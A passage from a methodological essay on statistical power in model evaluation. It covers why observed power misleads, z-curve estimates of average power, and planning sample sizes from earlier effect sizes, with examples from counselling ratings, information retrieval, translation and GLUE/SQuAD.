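The supplement gives the lowest, middle and highest observed power in each group of comparisons. The experts' ratings allow three comparisons between counsellors on each scale. For softening sustain talk, the observed powers are 0.18, 0.65 and 0.92. Another table in the supplement gives the t statistics for these comparisons as 1.05, 2.36 and 3.41, and converting them to observed power reproduces the three values.

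The middle value, 0.65, is the observed power for the comparison between GPT-4-turbo with the one-line instruction and with the structured prompt. The experts scored the structured version 0.33 points higher, with a p-value of 0.051. The power looks too high for a result that narrowly missed significance because the researchers adjusted the p-value for making three comparisons but did not adjust the power. Without the adjustment, the p-value is 0.02. Applying the same adjustment to the power raises the critical value of t from 1.98 to 2.37 and lowers observed power to 0.50, as expected for a p-value of 0.051.

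The equivalence tests show more clearly how observed power can mislead. Their margin was half the observed standard deviation of the scores. On each of the five scales, only one of the three expert comparisons passed, and the estimates show it was always the one between the two counsellors with the structured prompt. That comparison also had the lowest observed power on every scale, between 0.05 and 0.38. On the scale for encouraging clients to talk about change, the estimated difference between the two was 0.00 points, so observed power was 0.05. Yet the standard error was only 0.12 points, and the equivalence test gave a p-value below 0.001. Someone relying on observed power would dismiss this comparison as uninformative, although it gave the strongest evidence of similar scores.

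The margin is a weak point of these equivalence tests. For softening sustain talk, the margin of half a standard deviation is about 0.44 points, larger than the 0.33-point advantage of the structured prompt over the one-line instruction. Because it is based on the observed spread, the margin also widens when ratings are noisier. Kiuchi and colleagues did not choose it in advance as the smallest difference that matters, so they do not claim that the two counsellors are equivalent.

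### Simulating from a fitted model with simr

The researchers estimated the power of their main tests with simr, an R package. They used mixed models, which estimate average effects, such as the difference between two counsellors, while allowing for random variation between raters and between sessions. Simple power formulas seldom fit such designs, so simr uses Monte Carlo simulation. It repeatedly generates artificial scores from a model and counts how often the test is significant.

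According to the package manual, Green and MacLeod (2026), *Power Analysis for Generalised Linear Mixed Models by Simulation*, the function `powerSim` generates scores from the fitted model unless the user supplies another model. The true effect in every artificial dataset is then the effect that the researchers estimated from their own data, so the result is observed power, calculated by simulation instead of by formula. By default, the package displays a warning when someone uses an unmodified fitted model.

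Kiuchi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of ten tests, two for each scale. The first test on each scale was for a difference in the experts' scores among the three counsellors. The second was for an interaction, meaning that the gaps between the experts and the four language models changed from one counsellor to another. Estimated power was 1.00 for seven of the ten tests. For softening sustain talk, it was 0.86 for the experts' test and 0.94 for the interaction test. For empathy, it was 0.74 for the interaction test.

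The simulations seem to have used the fitted estimates. The supplement states that they ran "under the current model specifications" and mentions no changed effect. The simulated powers are also consistent with this. The interaction tests gave chi-squared statistics of 20.16 for softening sustain talk and 12.92 for empathy, each with 8 degrees of freedom. Treating these as the true effects gives powers of about 0.92 and 0.72, close to the simulated 0.94 and 0.74.

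The interaction for empathy was not significant (p = 0.115), yet its estimated power was 74%. This is an example of the exception that Hoenig and Heisey described, in which the test statistic has a skewed distribution and the 50% rule fails. The interaction has eight coefficients, because there are five kinds of rater and three counsellors. Noise adds about 1 to the statistic for each coefficient, so the statistic averages about 8 even with no true interaction. The simulations use the observed pattern, including its noise, as the true effect, and each simulation then adds new noise. The simulated statistics therefore average about 20.9, which is the observed 12.9 plus 8 and well above the 15.5 needed for significance.

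Observed power can therefore be fairly high in a test like this even when there is no effect. If the language models' gaps from the experts were the same for all three counsellors, the median test statistic would be about 7.3, which converts to an observed power of about 43%, although the true chance of a significant result would be 5%. A p-value of exactly 0.05 would convert to about 82%.

The supplement also gives a confidence interval for each simulated power, and for empathy it runs from 0.71 to 0.77. This interval reflects only the limited number of simulations. Running 100,000 simulations would shrink it towards a single value, but would not make the researchers more certain about the size of the true interaction.

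Tutorials differ in how they handle `powerSim`'s default, which is to use the observed effect. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial from 2018, fits a model to a published experiment, passes it directly to `powerSim` and concludes that the study was overpowered because nearly all the simulated results were significant. A tutorial by LADAL, an online resource for language researchers, warns that power calculations are misleading when the target effect comes from the data. The Change Lab's *Post-Hoc Power Sensitivity Analysis using the SESOI* (2024) starts with the default and gets a power of 45% along with the package's warning. It then varies the effect to find what the design could detect.

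Changing the effect takes one line of code. A user can replace the estimated coefficient in the fitted model with a chosen value and keep the estimated variances, or build an artificial model from chosen effects and variances. The effect should not come from the data, but the variances reasonably can, because they describe how noisy the ratings are.

For the comparisons between counsellors, we can calculate the minimum detectable effect from the published standard errors, without simulation. On softening sustain talk the standard error is 0.14 points, so after the adjustment for three comparisons the minimum detectable effect is about (2.37 + 0.84) × 0.14, or 0.45 points. A test on the experts' ratings would miss a true difference smaller than that more than one time in five. Researchers planning a similar study can use the minimum detectable effect, unlike the observed power of 0.65, to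 judge whether they need more ratings.

Choosing an effect is harder for the interaction, because its eight coefficients can combine in many ways. A researcher could assume, for example, that one language model overrates one counsellor by half a point and otherwise agrees with the experts, and then simulate the chance of detecting that pattern. Power would differ for other patterns, so the researcher would need to report the assumed pattern.

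## Average power across many published results

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto Mississauga who writes the blog Replication Index, defends power computed from observed results. In *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* he accepts Hoenig and Heisey's argument that the observed power of a single non-significant result only restates its p-value. But he argues that observed power can still estimate a test's unknown true power, just as a sample mean, also calculated entirely from the data, estimates an unknown population mean. The estimate from one test is poor, but he argues that many tests together can show how a body of published research performs.

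In his simplest example, five studies each have a 30% chance of a significant result, so the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A reader who finds five such successes and no failures can suspect that the researchers left out some failures.

### How selection inflates the average

Suppose researchers run 1,000 comparisons, each with a true power of 50%. Every true difference is then 1.96 standard errors, and the observed z values scatter around 1.96 with a standard deviation of 1. The individual values of observed power are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as Yuan and Maxwell found, but their average will nearly always be within 2 points of 50%.

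If journals publish only the 500 or so significant results, the observed power of those results is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so it averages 75%. A reader would expect three-quarters of the published results to be significant again in an exact repeat, but only half would be. Collecting more published results would not help, because the average would stay at 75%.

Readers can still estimate the true power from the published z values. The significant z values would average 2.34 if none of the comparisons involved a true difference, 2.76 at 50% power, and 3.15 at 80% power. A reader who knows that journals dropped the non-significant results can infer 50% power from an average of 2.76.

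Real collections mix weak and strong tests. The table compares the example with another 1,000 tests, half with 20% power and half with 80%.

| | All tests have 50% power | Half have 20%, half have 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average true power, all 1,000 tests | 50% | 50% |
| Average observed power, all 1,000 tests | 50% | 50% |
| Expected significant results | 500 | 500 |
| Average true power, significant results | 50% | 68% |
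| Average observed power, significant results | 75% | 80% |

In the mixed collection, about 100 of the significant results come from weak tests and 400 from strong ones, so their true power averages 68%. Selecting for significance raises the average true power here because strong tests reach significance more often. Observed power overestimates even this higher average.

Averaging does not remove the bias of observed power either. In the mixed collection, observed power averages 28% for the weak tests and 72% for the strong ones. The errors in these two averages cancel, which is the only reason the overall average is right before selection.

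### Z-curve

Brunner and Schimmack (2020), in *Estimating Population Mean Power Under Conditions of Heterogeneity and Selection for Significance*, developed a method called z-curve to correct for the missing results. It converts each significant p-value to the z value that would produce it in a two-sided test. It sets aside results with z above 6, assuming their power is practically 100%. The method then smooths the distribution of the remaining z values and fits a weighted mixture of normal curves to it. Each curve has a standard deviation of 1 and covers only z values above 1.96, the significance cutoff for publication.

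Each curve's centre corresponds to a power, such as 80% for a curve centred at 2.80. The weighted average of these powers, with the results above 6 added back at 100%, estimates the average true power of the significant results. Since z-curve needs only p-values, it can combine different kinds of test. It assumes that a significant result's chance of publication does not depend on how small its p-value is.

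A later version, in the R package zcurve, fixes the centres at the whole numbers from 0 to 6 and estimates only the weights. It reports two averages of true power. The expected replication rate (ERR) is the average for the significant results, which is 68% in the mixed example. The expected discovery rate (EDR) is the average for all the tests that researchers ran, including the unpublished ones, which is 50%. Tests without a true difference count as having 5% power. Users compare the EDR with the share of published results that are significant, and treat a large gap as evidence of selective publication.

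The EDR is harder to estimate because it depends on unpublished results. Brunner and Schimmack prove that the EDR, the average power before selection, equals one divided by the average of 1/power among the significant results. Suppose that 95% of the significant results come from tests with 80% power and 5% from comparisons with no true difference. The ERR is then 76%, but the EDR is 46%, because each published false positive implies about 19 unpublished tests with nonsignificant results. A model that overlooked the false positives would estimate both rates at 80%, which is 4 points too high for the ERR and 34 points too high for the EDR.

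### How well z-curve performs in simulations

Brunner and Schimmack tested z-curve on simulated sets of significant results with known average power. In one condition, each set had 1,000 F tests, effect sizes varied widely and the true average power was 50%. The z-curve estimates averaged 49%. Estimates from p-curve and p-uniform, which assume one common effect size, averaged 76% and nearly 100%. The developers of p-curve dispute that varying effect sizes bias their method. On their blog, Data Colada, they show a simulation in which p-curve estimated 94% when the true power was 93%. This is a lenient test because an estimate has little room to overshoot when power is already that high.

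A maximum likelihood method was slightly more accurate than z-curve when it assumed the correct distribution of effect sizes. When Brunner and Schimmack gave it the wrong distribution, its average error at 50% power was 3.5 percentage points, against 1.9 for z-curve. With a single effect size and 50% power, z-curve's average error fell from 12 points with 15 tests to 7 with 50 and 4 with 250.

The simulations above concern the power of significant results. For the EDR, Erik van Zwet (2026), in *concerns about the z curve method*, simulated 100 sets of 100 tests in which a quarter had no true effect and the rest had 98% power. Z-curve missed the null effects entirely in 40 sets. Its 95% interval for the EDR contained the true value in only 65 sets, although the package widens that interval by 5 points in each direction as a precaution. The interval for the ERR contained the true value in every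 set.

Schimmack objected that real literatures usually look different, with fewer and fewer results as z rises above 1.96. In *Once more about the z-curve method*, Van Zwet then simulated a mixture with that shape. The true EDR was 25%, but the estimates averaged 35% and the intervals contained the true value 89% of the time. Each set had only about 25 significant results. When Schimmack repeated the simulation with 100 significant results per set, 95 of 100 intervals contained the true value. František Bartoš, who maintains the package, added a warning for sets with fewer than 300 significant results, but Schimmack considers 50 sufficient.

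The assumption about selection matters even in large collections of results. Schimmack and Soto (2026) concede in *A Response to Pek et al.’s Commentary on Z-Curve* that z-curve can overestimate the expected discovery rate (EDR) if researchers also suppress their smaller significant effects.

### The critics of average power

McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2020), in *Average Power*, argue that even estimates of average power are too noisy to use. They simulated the easiest case, in which every study has the same true power and the analyst uses the correct model. With 30 studies at 50% power and no selection, 95% of the estimates fell between 36% and 64%. With 30 significant results and a correct adjustment for selection, the range was 24% to 70%.

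McShane and colleagues consider a range of 20 points the widest acceptable. Without selection, an analyst needs more than 60 studies to meet that standard. With selection, even 100 significant results can leave a range of 27 points.

These figures agree with the ones that support z-curve. For 50 significant results, McShane and colleagues report a range of up to 37 points. Brunner and Schimmack's average error of 7 points for 50 tests implies about the same range if the errors are roughly normal. The two groups disagree about how much precision a reader needs.

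Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, call the 20-point limit arbitrary. They argue that an interval from 10% to 40% is wide but still shows that the studies had low power. Their main example is a collection of more than 800 significant results on terror management, the theory that reminders of death change people's beliefs and behaviour. Z-curve gives an ERR of 19%, with an interval from 12% to 25%, and an EDR of 8%, with an interval from 5% to 17%. If the model of selection is right, most exact replications of these studies would fail.

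Smaller collections of studies support McShane and colleagues, who compare three analyses of power posing, the idea that adopting confident postures changes how people feel and act. An analysis of 33 studies estimated average power at 5%, with an interval from 5% to 18%. Two analyses of 53 studies, including those 33, estimated it at 44% and 29%, with intervals more than 40 points wide. The smaller dataset had the narrowest interval because its estimate was close to the 5% minimum, where intervals are always narrow. Readers therefore cannot judge an estimate's precision from the width of its interval alone.

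McShane and colleagues also object that average power does not predict whether real replications will succeed. It equals the expected rate of significant results only if researchers repeat every study with the same sample size and true effect, which they rarely do. Soto and Schimmack agree but say that their purpose is to judge the completed studies.

Pek, Hoisington-Shaw and Wegener make a more basic objection in a 2024 paper that Soto and Schimmack quote. They call it "a fatal ontological error" to apply a probability about random data to data already observed, since a finished study either gave a significant result or did not. Soto and Schimmack reply that a coin that has landed heads still has a probability of landing heads. This reply is convincing because the true power of a test does not change when researchers see the result. Estimating that power is ordinary inference, and the difficulty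 is getting a precise estimate.

Schimmack adds that critics apply a double standard, because many of them recommend using effect sizes from old studies to plan new ones. In one example from McShane and Böckenholt, the observed effect implies a power of 65%, but the ends of its confidence interval imply 6% and 99%. Anyone who plans a replication from this estimate faces the same uncertainty. The argument does not apply to researchers who plan for the smallest difference they care about, as in Miller's 3-point example, because they do not need an estimate of the true effect.

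### Sakai's review of information-retrieval papers

The closest example to model evaluation comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. Its researchers typically run two systems on the same queries and compare their average scores, often with a paired t test. *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* (Sakai, 2016) examined every full paper from the SIGIR conference and every paper from the journal TOIS between 2006 and 2015, and computed power wherever the published numbers allowed it. The power calculations covered only a minority of the papers.

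| Papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Examined | 1,055 |
| Included a table of average scores that seemed to need a significance test | 862 |
| Reported a significance test | 565 |
| Also gave a usable p-value or test statistic | 200 |
| Used a t test or analysis of variance, so that Sakai could compute power | 133 |

Sakai took one result from each of the 133 papers. For a paired t test on n queries, Sakai divided the t statistic by √n to get the standardised effect, then computed the power of the same test at that effect, which is the observed power. Sakai called an experiment overpowered if its observed power was 99% or more and underpowered if it was 50% or less. Of the 133 papers, 38 (29%) were overpowered, 9 (7%) were underpowered and 86 fell in between.

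Hoenig and Heisey's argument applies to these labels. For a t test on a reasonably large sample, "underpowered" means a p-value above about 0.05 and "overpowered" means one below about 0.00002. Of the five SIGIR papers with underpowered t tests, four have t values between 0.95 and 1.56. The fifth has a listed t of 2.60, but its listed effect size and power correspond to a t of about 1.6. The 7% is therefore roughly the share of non-significant results, and it does not measure how many experiments were too small.

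The overpowered group includes very different experiments. One comparison used 5.4 million search impressions, enough for a negligible difference to reach significance easily, and had a standardised effect of 0.007. Another used 23 items and had a large effect of 2.2. Of the 19 overpowered t tests in SIGIR papers, six had effects below 0.1 and ten had effects above 0.7. Readers can tell these cases apart from the effect sizes Sakai lists, but not from the power figures.

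Treating bounds on p-values as exact values also distorts the results. Sakai accepted "p < 0.001" as precise enough for the calculation, but a p-value of exactly 0.001 corresponds to an observed power of about 91%. A paper that reported only this bound could be placed in the middle group even if its actual p-value was far smaller.

Sakai also used the observed effects to recommend sample sizes for future experiments. One user study with 28 participants had a standardised effect of 0.18, and Sakai recommended 244 participants for a similar study. The 95% interval for that effect runs from about −0.2 to 0.55. A sample of 28 would be enough for 80% power if the true effect were 0.55, but no sample would be large enough if it were zero.

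By Schimmack's standard, the review collected useful material, but the powers still needed to be averaged and adjusted for selection. Sakai did neither, despite acknowledging that researchers tend not to report non-significant results. Someone could now apply z-curve to the roughly 100 significant t tests. That number would meet Schimmack's minimum of 50 results but trigger the package's warning, and McShane and colleagues would expect a range of up to 27 points even under ideal conditions.

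The choice of results would also be a problem. For one paper, Sakai took the largest difference in a table, and z-curve does not model that kind of selection. For another, the chosen test compared the demographics of participant groups, which was not the study's main question. The 133 papers are also only 15% of the 862 that seemed to need a test, and researchers who report exact statistics may differ from those who do not.

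### What a similar estimate for machine learning would need

Estimating the average power of machine learning papers would first require exact test statistics. For comparisons of accuracy, papers would only need to report how many items only the first model got right and how many only the second did, since readers could compute McNemar's test from those two counts. In Sakai's sample, 65% of the papers that reported a significance test gave neither a usable p-value nor a test statistic.

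The simulations suggest that the collection would also need several hundred significant results for a usable ERR, and more for the EDR if many weak tests went unpublished. Studies in other fields have used far more results. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues estimated power in political science from 16,649 tests, using average effects from 351 meta-analyses. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) fits a model of selection to 326,060 z values from medical abstracts, with intervals designed to keep their stated coverage.

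Many comparisons in machine learning are not independent, so a simple count would overstate the evidence. If 50 papers compare their models with the same baseline on the same test set, and the baseline happened to score low on those items, all 50 new models look better. Similarly, one paper that compares two models on 20 benchmarks does not provide 20 independent results. An analyst would need to choose one main comparison per paper by a rule fixed in advance, and allow for shared baselines and test sets.

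Modeling selection is the hardest part. Z-curve assumes that results are published because they crossed the 5% significance threshold. Researchers who present a new model may instead report the benchmarks on which it gained most, or publish whenever it beats the previous best score, with no significance test. Selecting the largest gains would break z-curve's assumption, a kind of violation that Schimmack and Soto concede. An analyst would have to model the actual rule or collect results from a source that reports every comparison. Card and colleagues avoided this step by taking effect sizes from earlier papers when they estimated the power of papers on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

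## Simulating power from a known distribution: the NLPStatTest toolkit

To find the power of a single comparison, researchers need an effect size from outside that comparison. NLPStatTest, a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, has a procedure for this. Users supply a file in which each line gives the two systems' scores on the same evaluation unit, which is a sentence or group of sentences that receives a single score. The program checks the shape of the distribution of score differences, lists suitable tests, and calculates the p-value, effect size and power.

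Zhu and colleagues' NLPStatTest calculates power before and after an evaluation. Beforehand, the user enters the expected mean and standard deviation of the score differences, and a t-test formula gives the number of units needed. After a test, if the differences follow a known distribution, the program generates artificial data from it, using a mean difference that the user has estimated from a meta-analysis of earlier studies. If the distribution is unknown, the program resamples the actual scores with the bootstrap.

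Both methods also appear in a master's thesis from the same year, *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing* (Zhu, 2020). Like Faul and colleagues, Zhu uses "post hoc power" to mean power at an effect that the researcher specifies, and the simulation method calculates this kind of power. The thesis leaves meta-analysis for future work, so users have to pool the earlier results themselves.

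### The Monte Carlo algorithm

The thesis gives the simulation as a loop inside another loop. For a paired comparison, it works as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for the per-item differences, including the true mean difference, and choose a test and a significance level.
2. Choose a number of items, n.
3. Draw n artificial differences from the distribution.
4. Run the test on them and record whether the p-value is below the significance level.
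5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The share of significant results estimates the power with n items.
6. Go back to step 2 with the next value of n.

The result is a power curve, which plots power against the number of items. If the differences are normal and the test is a t test, the formula Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96) gives nearly the same curve without simulation. Simulation is more useful for tests that have no simple power formula, or for comparing several tests on the same artificial data.

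Each point on the curve is an estimated proportion, so it has sampling error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) gives the standard error as √(P(1 − P)/B), where P is the estimated power and B is the number of repetitions. At 80% power, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 0.4 with 10,000. It is largest at 50% power, where 10,000 repetitions give 0.5 points. The same paper reviewed one volume of a statistics journal and found that only four of the 87 simulation studies that stated their number of repetitions justified the choice.

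More repetitions do not correct a mistake in the setup. One check is to rerun the simulation with the true difference set to zero. About 5% of the results should then be significant. If the share is much higher, the test produces too many false positives and its power figures are hard to interpret. Another check is to generate one very large dataset and compare its standard deviation with the intended one. Statisticians usually write a normal distribution with its mean and variance, but many programs expect the mean and standard deviation, and *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* reports that this difference has misled several good programmers.

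### Two synthetic cases

Zhu first tested the method on invented data with two independent samples drawn from normal distributions, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The size of each sample ranged from 2 to 200. The t test, a bootstrap test, a permutation test and the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, all reached 80% power with roughly 100 observations per sample or slightly fewer.

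This agrees with the formula for the t test. The difference between the two sample means has a variance of (1² + 3²)/n, or 10/n. For 80% power, the true difference of 1 must equal 2.80 standard errors, so n is 2.80² × 10, or about 79 per sample. Near this sample size, each extra observation per sample adds about half a percentage point of power, so a simulation error of 1.3 points would change the required n by only two or three.

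Zhu writes the second distribution as N(1, 3), where 3 could be read as either the variance or the standard deviation. If it were the variance, 32 observations per sample would be enough. Zhu states in the text that 3 is the standard deviation, and the generated data are consistent with that. The middle half of the second sample runs from −0.94 to 2.97, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9.

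The second case shows what happens when a test does not suit the data. Zhu drew one system's scores from a skewed distribution and added noise from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0.5 to get the other system's paired scores. A Cauchy distribution is symmetric like the normal but produces far more extreme values. Most of the differences in the sample were smaller than 2 in absolute value, but one was about 118.

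The paired t test had low power at every sample size in this simulation. A Cauchy distribution has such extreme values that it has no mean, and the average of 1,000 values varies as widely as a single value, so collecting more pairs does not help a test of the mean. The distribution does have a median, which is 0.5 here. A bootstrap test and a sign test based on the median reached 80% power with about 100 pairs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, needed about 150.

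These figures are rough readings from a graph, but the sign test figure is easy to check. A difference drawn from this distribution is positive 64.8% of the time. An ordinary sign test, which counts positive and negative differences, would need about 88 pairs to distinguish that share from 50% with 80% power.

Real evaluation scores are less extreme. BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, runs from 0 to 1, so differences in BLEU lie between −1 and 1 and always have a mean. They can still be far from normal. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.112 but range from −0.83 to 0.51, and they fail the program's normality test. A t test would still work well on thousands of sentences, because the average of many bounded differences is close to normal. But simulating normal differences to find the power of the Wilcoxon test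 could give a misleading answer, because that test gains power when the tails are heavy.

Median-based tests are also less suitable when each answer is either right or wrong. If two models disagree on 10% of items, the difference is zero on the other 90%, so the median difference is zero even when one model is clearly more accurate.

### Pooling an effect size from earlier studies

Zhu chose the true differences in both synthetic cases, so the effect size was known. For real systems, the toolkit paper recommends estimating it from earlier studies. The usual method is a weighted average that favours more precise studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes the inverse-variance method, which weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its estimate. These weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible.

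Suppose three earlier papers tested a similar improvement to a translation system and found gains of 0.8, 0.4 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Gain | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 24% |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 67% |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 9% |

The weighted average is 0.60 points, below the simple average of 0.90, because the least precise study had the largest gain. The standard error of the pooled gain is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.24 points. None of the three gains is significant alone, but the 95% interval for the pooled gain, from 0.12 to 1.08 points, excludes zero.

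Suppose a new evaluation compares two systems on 2,000 items, and the per-item differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is 30/√2,000, or 0.67 points. If the true gain is 0.60 points, the power is about 15%. The test set would need about 19,700 items for 80% power.

Unlike observed power, this 15% does not depend on the new result, as long as the researchers leave their own comparison out of the meta-analysis. Including it would make the pooled estimate depend partly on the observed effect. The researchers could report that an improvement of the size seen in earlier work would usually have failed to reach significance on their test set, and that a significant gain would have to be at least 1.3 points, more than twice the pooled estimate.

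The calculation above is a fixed-effect meta-analysis, which is simplest to interpret if all three studies estimate the same true gain. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true gain differs between studies, for instance because they used different languages or baselines. *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* gives the weights for this model as 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true gains. If τ were 0.5 points, the weights would be more equal, and the pooled gain would rise to 0.74 points with a standard error of 0.41.

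Three studies are too few to estimate τ. The gains in the example vary no more than sampling error would explain, so a standard estimate of τ would be zero, but this is weak evidence that the true gains are equal. Deeks and colleagues warn that meta-analyses can be seriously misleading when researchers do not consider variation in the true gains, or biases in how studies are designed and reported. Published gains tend to be too large, and pooling them does not remove the bias.

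### Averaging power over an uncertain effect

A single figure of 15% does not show the uncertainty about the gain. The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation for a range of gains. The table does this for the fixed-effect estimate, the values one standard error above and below it, and the ends of its 95% interval.

| Assumed true gain | Power with 2,000 items | Power with 19,700 items | Items for 80% power |
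|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (lower end of interval) | 5% | 9% | 498,000 |
| 0.35 (one SE below) | 8% | 38% | 56,300 |
| 0.60 (pooled estimate) | 15% | 80% | 19,700 |
| 0.84 (one SE above) | 24% | 98% | 9,900 |
| 1.08 (upper end of interval) | 36% | > 99% | 6,100 |

The 2,000-item evaluation has low power for every gain in the interval, so researchers can call it underpowered without knowing the exact gain. The 19,700-item evaluation is harder to judge because its power could be anywhere from 9% to nearly 100%.

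Statisticians who plan clinical trials often summarise such a range by averaging power over it. They weight the power at each effect by the effect's probability under a prior, a distribution that describes their uncertainty about the effect. The result is commonly called assurance. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) estimates it by simulation when no formula is available. The Monte Carlo algorithm then needs one extra step to draw a true gain from the prior before generating each artificial dataset. The R package *Spower*, documented on RDocumentation, supports this kind of calculation.

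In the translation example, a natural prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With 19,700 items, power averaged over this prior is 71%, compared with 80% at a true gain of exactly 0.60. The average is lower because power can rise by at most 20 points if the true gain is larger than 0.60, but can fall much further if it is smaller. Raising average power to 80% would take about 29,000 items. With 2,000 items, average power is 16%, almost the same as the power at the pooled estimate.

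*A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials* (Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists a dozen names for this average, including "expected power" and "probability of success". Some authors use the same names for different quantities. The simplest version averages over every possible effect, so it also counts significant results when the true effect is zero, negligible or in the wrong direction. Kunzmann and colleagues prefer to reserve the word "power" for averages over effects large enough to matter.

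The distinction matters when the prior is wide. Suppose the true gains vary between studies with a τ of 0.5 points. The prior for a new system must then include both this variation and the uncertainty about the average, so it has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.64. Under this prior, there is a 13% chance that the new system is worse. Even an unlimited number of items therefore could not raise the probability of a significant gain above 87%, so a 90% target would be impossible to reach.

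Averaging also lets high power at large gains make up for low power at small ones. Kunzmann and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this, in which researchers choose a cautious value from the prior and plan for 80% power at that value. With the fixed-effect prior, the true gain has an 84% chance of exceeding 0.35 points, so a test set of 56,300 items has an 84% chance of providing at least 80% power. That is nearly twice as many items as an average power of 80% requires.

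### How the evaluation unit changes d

The example pooled raw gains, which makes sense only if the earlier studies used the same scale. When scales differ, meta-analysts often pool standardised effects such as Cohen's d instead. In language processing, d also depends on the evaluation unit, and researchers can choose different units for the same data.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the choice of unit size with data from the WMT 2017 translation competition. They shuffled the sentences and averaged the scores in groups of 15, because the competition's organisers considered 15 sentence scores enough for a reliable measure of quality. Averaging 15 independent differences leaves their mean unchanged but divides their standard deviation by √15, or 3.87, so d becomes 3.87 times larger. The number of units falls to a fifteenth, so d√n stays the same, and the power of a t test hardly changes as long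 as many units remain.

The BLEU example from the toolkit paper shows what goes wrong when a researcher uses d from one design to plan another. The mean difference is 0.00413 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so d for single sentences is 0.037. If that were the true effect, a new evaluation would need about 5,800 sentences for 80% power. With groups of 15, d is 0.142 and the evaluation would need 387 groups, which is again about 5,800 sentences. But a researcher who used 0.142 to plan a test on single sentences would collect only 387 sentences, and the test would have 11% power. A researcher who used 0.037 to plan a test on groups of 15 would collect about 87,000 sentences, 15 times as many as necessary.

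The factor of √15 applies only if the sentences in a group are independent. Shuffling makes this approximately true. Sentences from the same news article often resemble each other in difficulty. If their score differences had a correlation of 0.1, averaging 15 sentences from one article would multiply d by about 2.5 instead of 3.87. When sentences are correlated, converting d between designs requires an estimate of the correlation.

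Psychologists face the same problem when they average each participant's responses over many items. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* found a d of 0.087 for one experiment using the variation in individual responses, and much larger values using averages.

The choice of standard deviation can also change d, even without averaging. For the Cauchy data, Zhu reports a d of 0.291, which is consistent with dividing by the pooled standard deviation of the two systems' scores. The paired t test gave a p-value of 0.04 on 100 pairs, which implies a d of about 0.21 if we divide by the standard deviation of the per-item differences. Only the second value is right for a power calculation for a paired test. A researcher who used 0.291 would plan for about 93 pairs, but 0.21 would require about 180. A published d is safe to reuse only if the paper also states the evaluation unit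 and the standard deviation used. If the paper gives the raw difference and the per-item standard deviation, later researchers can calculate d for their own design.

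## Effect sizes taken from earlier papers: GLUE and SQuAD

NLPStatTest users must find an effect size in earlier studies themselves. Card, Henderson and colleagues did this for the GLUE tasks and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They collected the gains that papers had reported and asked how often the test sets could have detected gains of that size. The paper also covers translation scores and human ratings, but this analysis concerns accuracy, where each answer is right or wrong.

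The study's figures describe the leaderboards as they stood on 6 May 2020, when researchers competed to beat the best published score, often by less than a point. Most of the papers in the sample reported no significance test on the test set.

### Two inputs for McNemar's test

A researcher can simulate a comparison of two models without knowing how accurate either one is. McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, which exactly one model gets right, so the simulation needs only the accuracy difference Δ and the agreement rate P, the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. The new model alone is right on a share (1 − P + Δ)/2 of the items, and the old model alone on (1 − P − Δ)/2.

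In the paper's 500-item example, the two models agree on 90% of items and the new model is 2 points more accurate, so only the new model is right on 6% of items and only the old model is right on 4%. Each simulated test set consists of 500 draws from these probabilities, and the program counts the significant results that favour the new model.

The standard error is about √(discordant share/n), so the agreement rate matters as much as the number of items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* gives an example in which a 3.0-point gain was more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the two methods compared for the smaller gain disagreed less often.

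The formula is accurate at ordinary test-set sizes, but its accuracy depends somewhat on the version of the McNemar test. Kotawala simulated 500-item comparisons for which the formula predicts 80% power. The standard version had a median power of 79%, while the exact and continuity-corrected versions had 76%. Kotawala also computed the necessary number of questions for three real pairs of models and drew samples of that size from their results. Power in these samples was between 80% and 83%.

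Power calculators are a bigger source of error, because many of them assume that each model answers a separate set of questions. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. Kotawala's paired formula gives 1,028 questions for 80% power. G\*Power gives 736 per model, and a user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gets 515. This shortcut is wrong because it counts the variance of only one model's score, while the variance of the difference depends on both. A test on 515 questions would have about 51% power.

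### Three sources for the inputs

Card and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the difference and the agreement rate before running a test.

Researchers who have both models' predictions on validation data, the questions set aside for development, can measure the accuracy difference and the agreement rate there. To check how well these measurements match test results, Card and colleagues compared every pair of the 144 models that remained on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard after they removed seven submissions that looked faulty. The correlation between validation and test results was 0.99 for both quantities.

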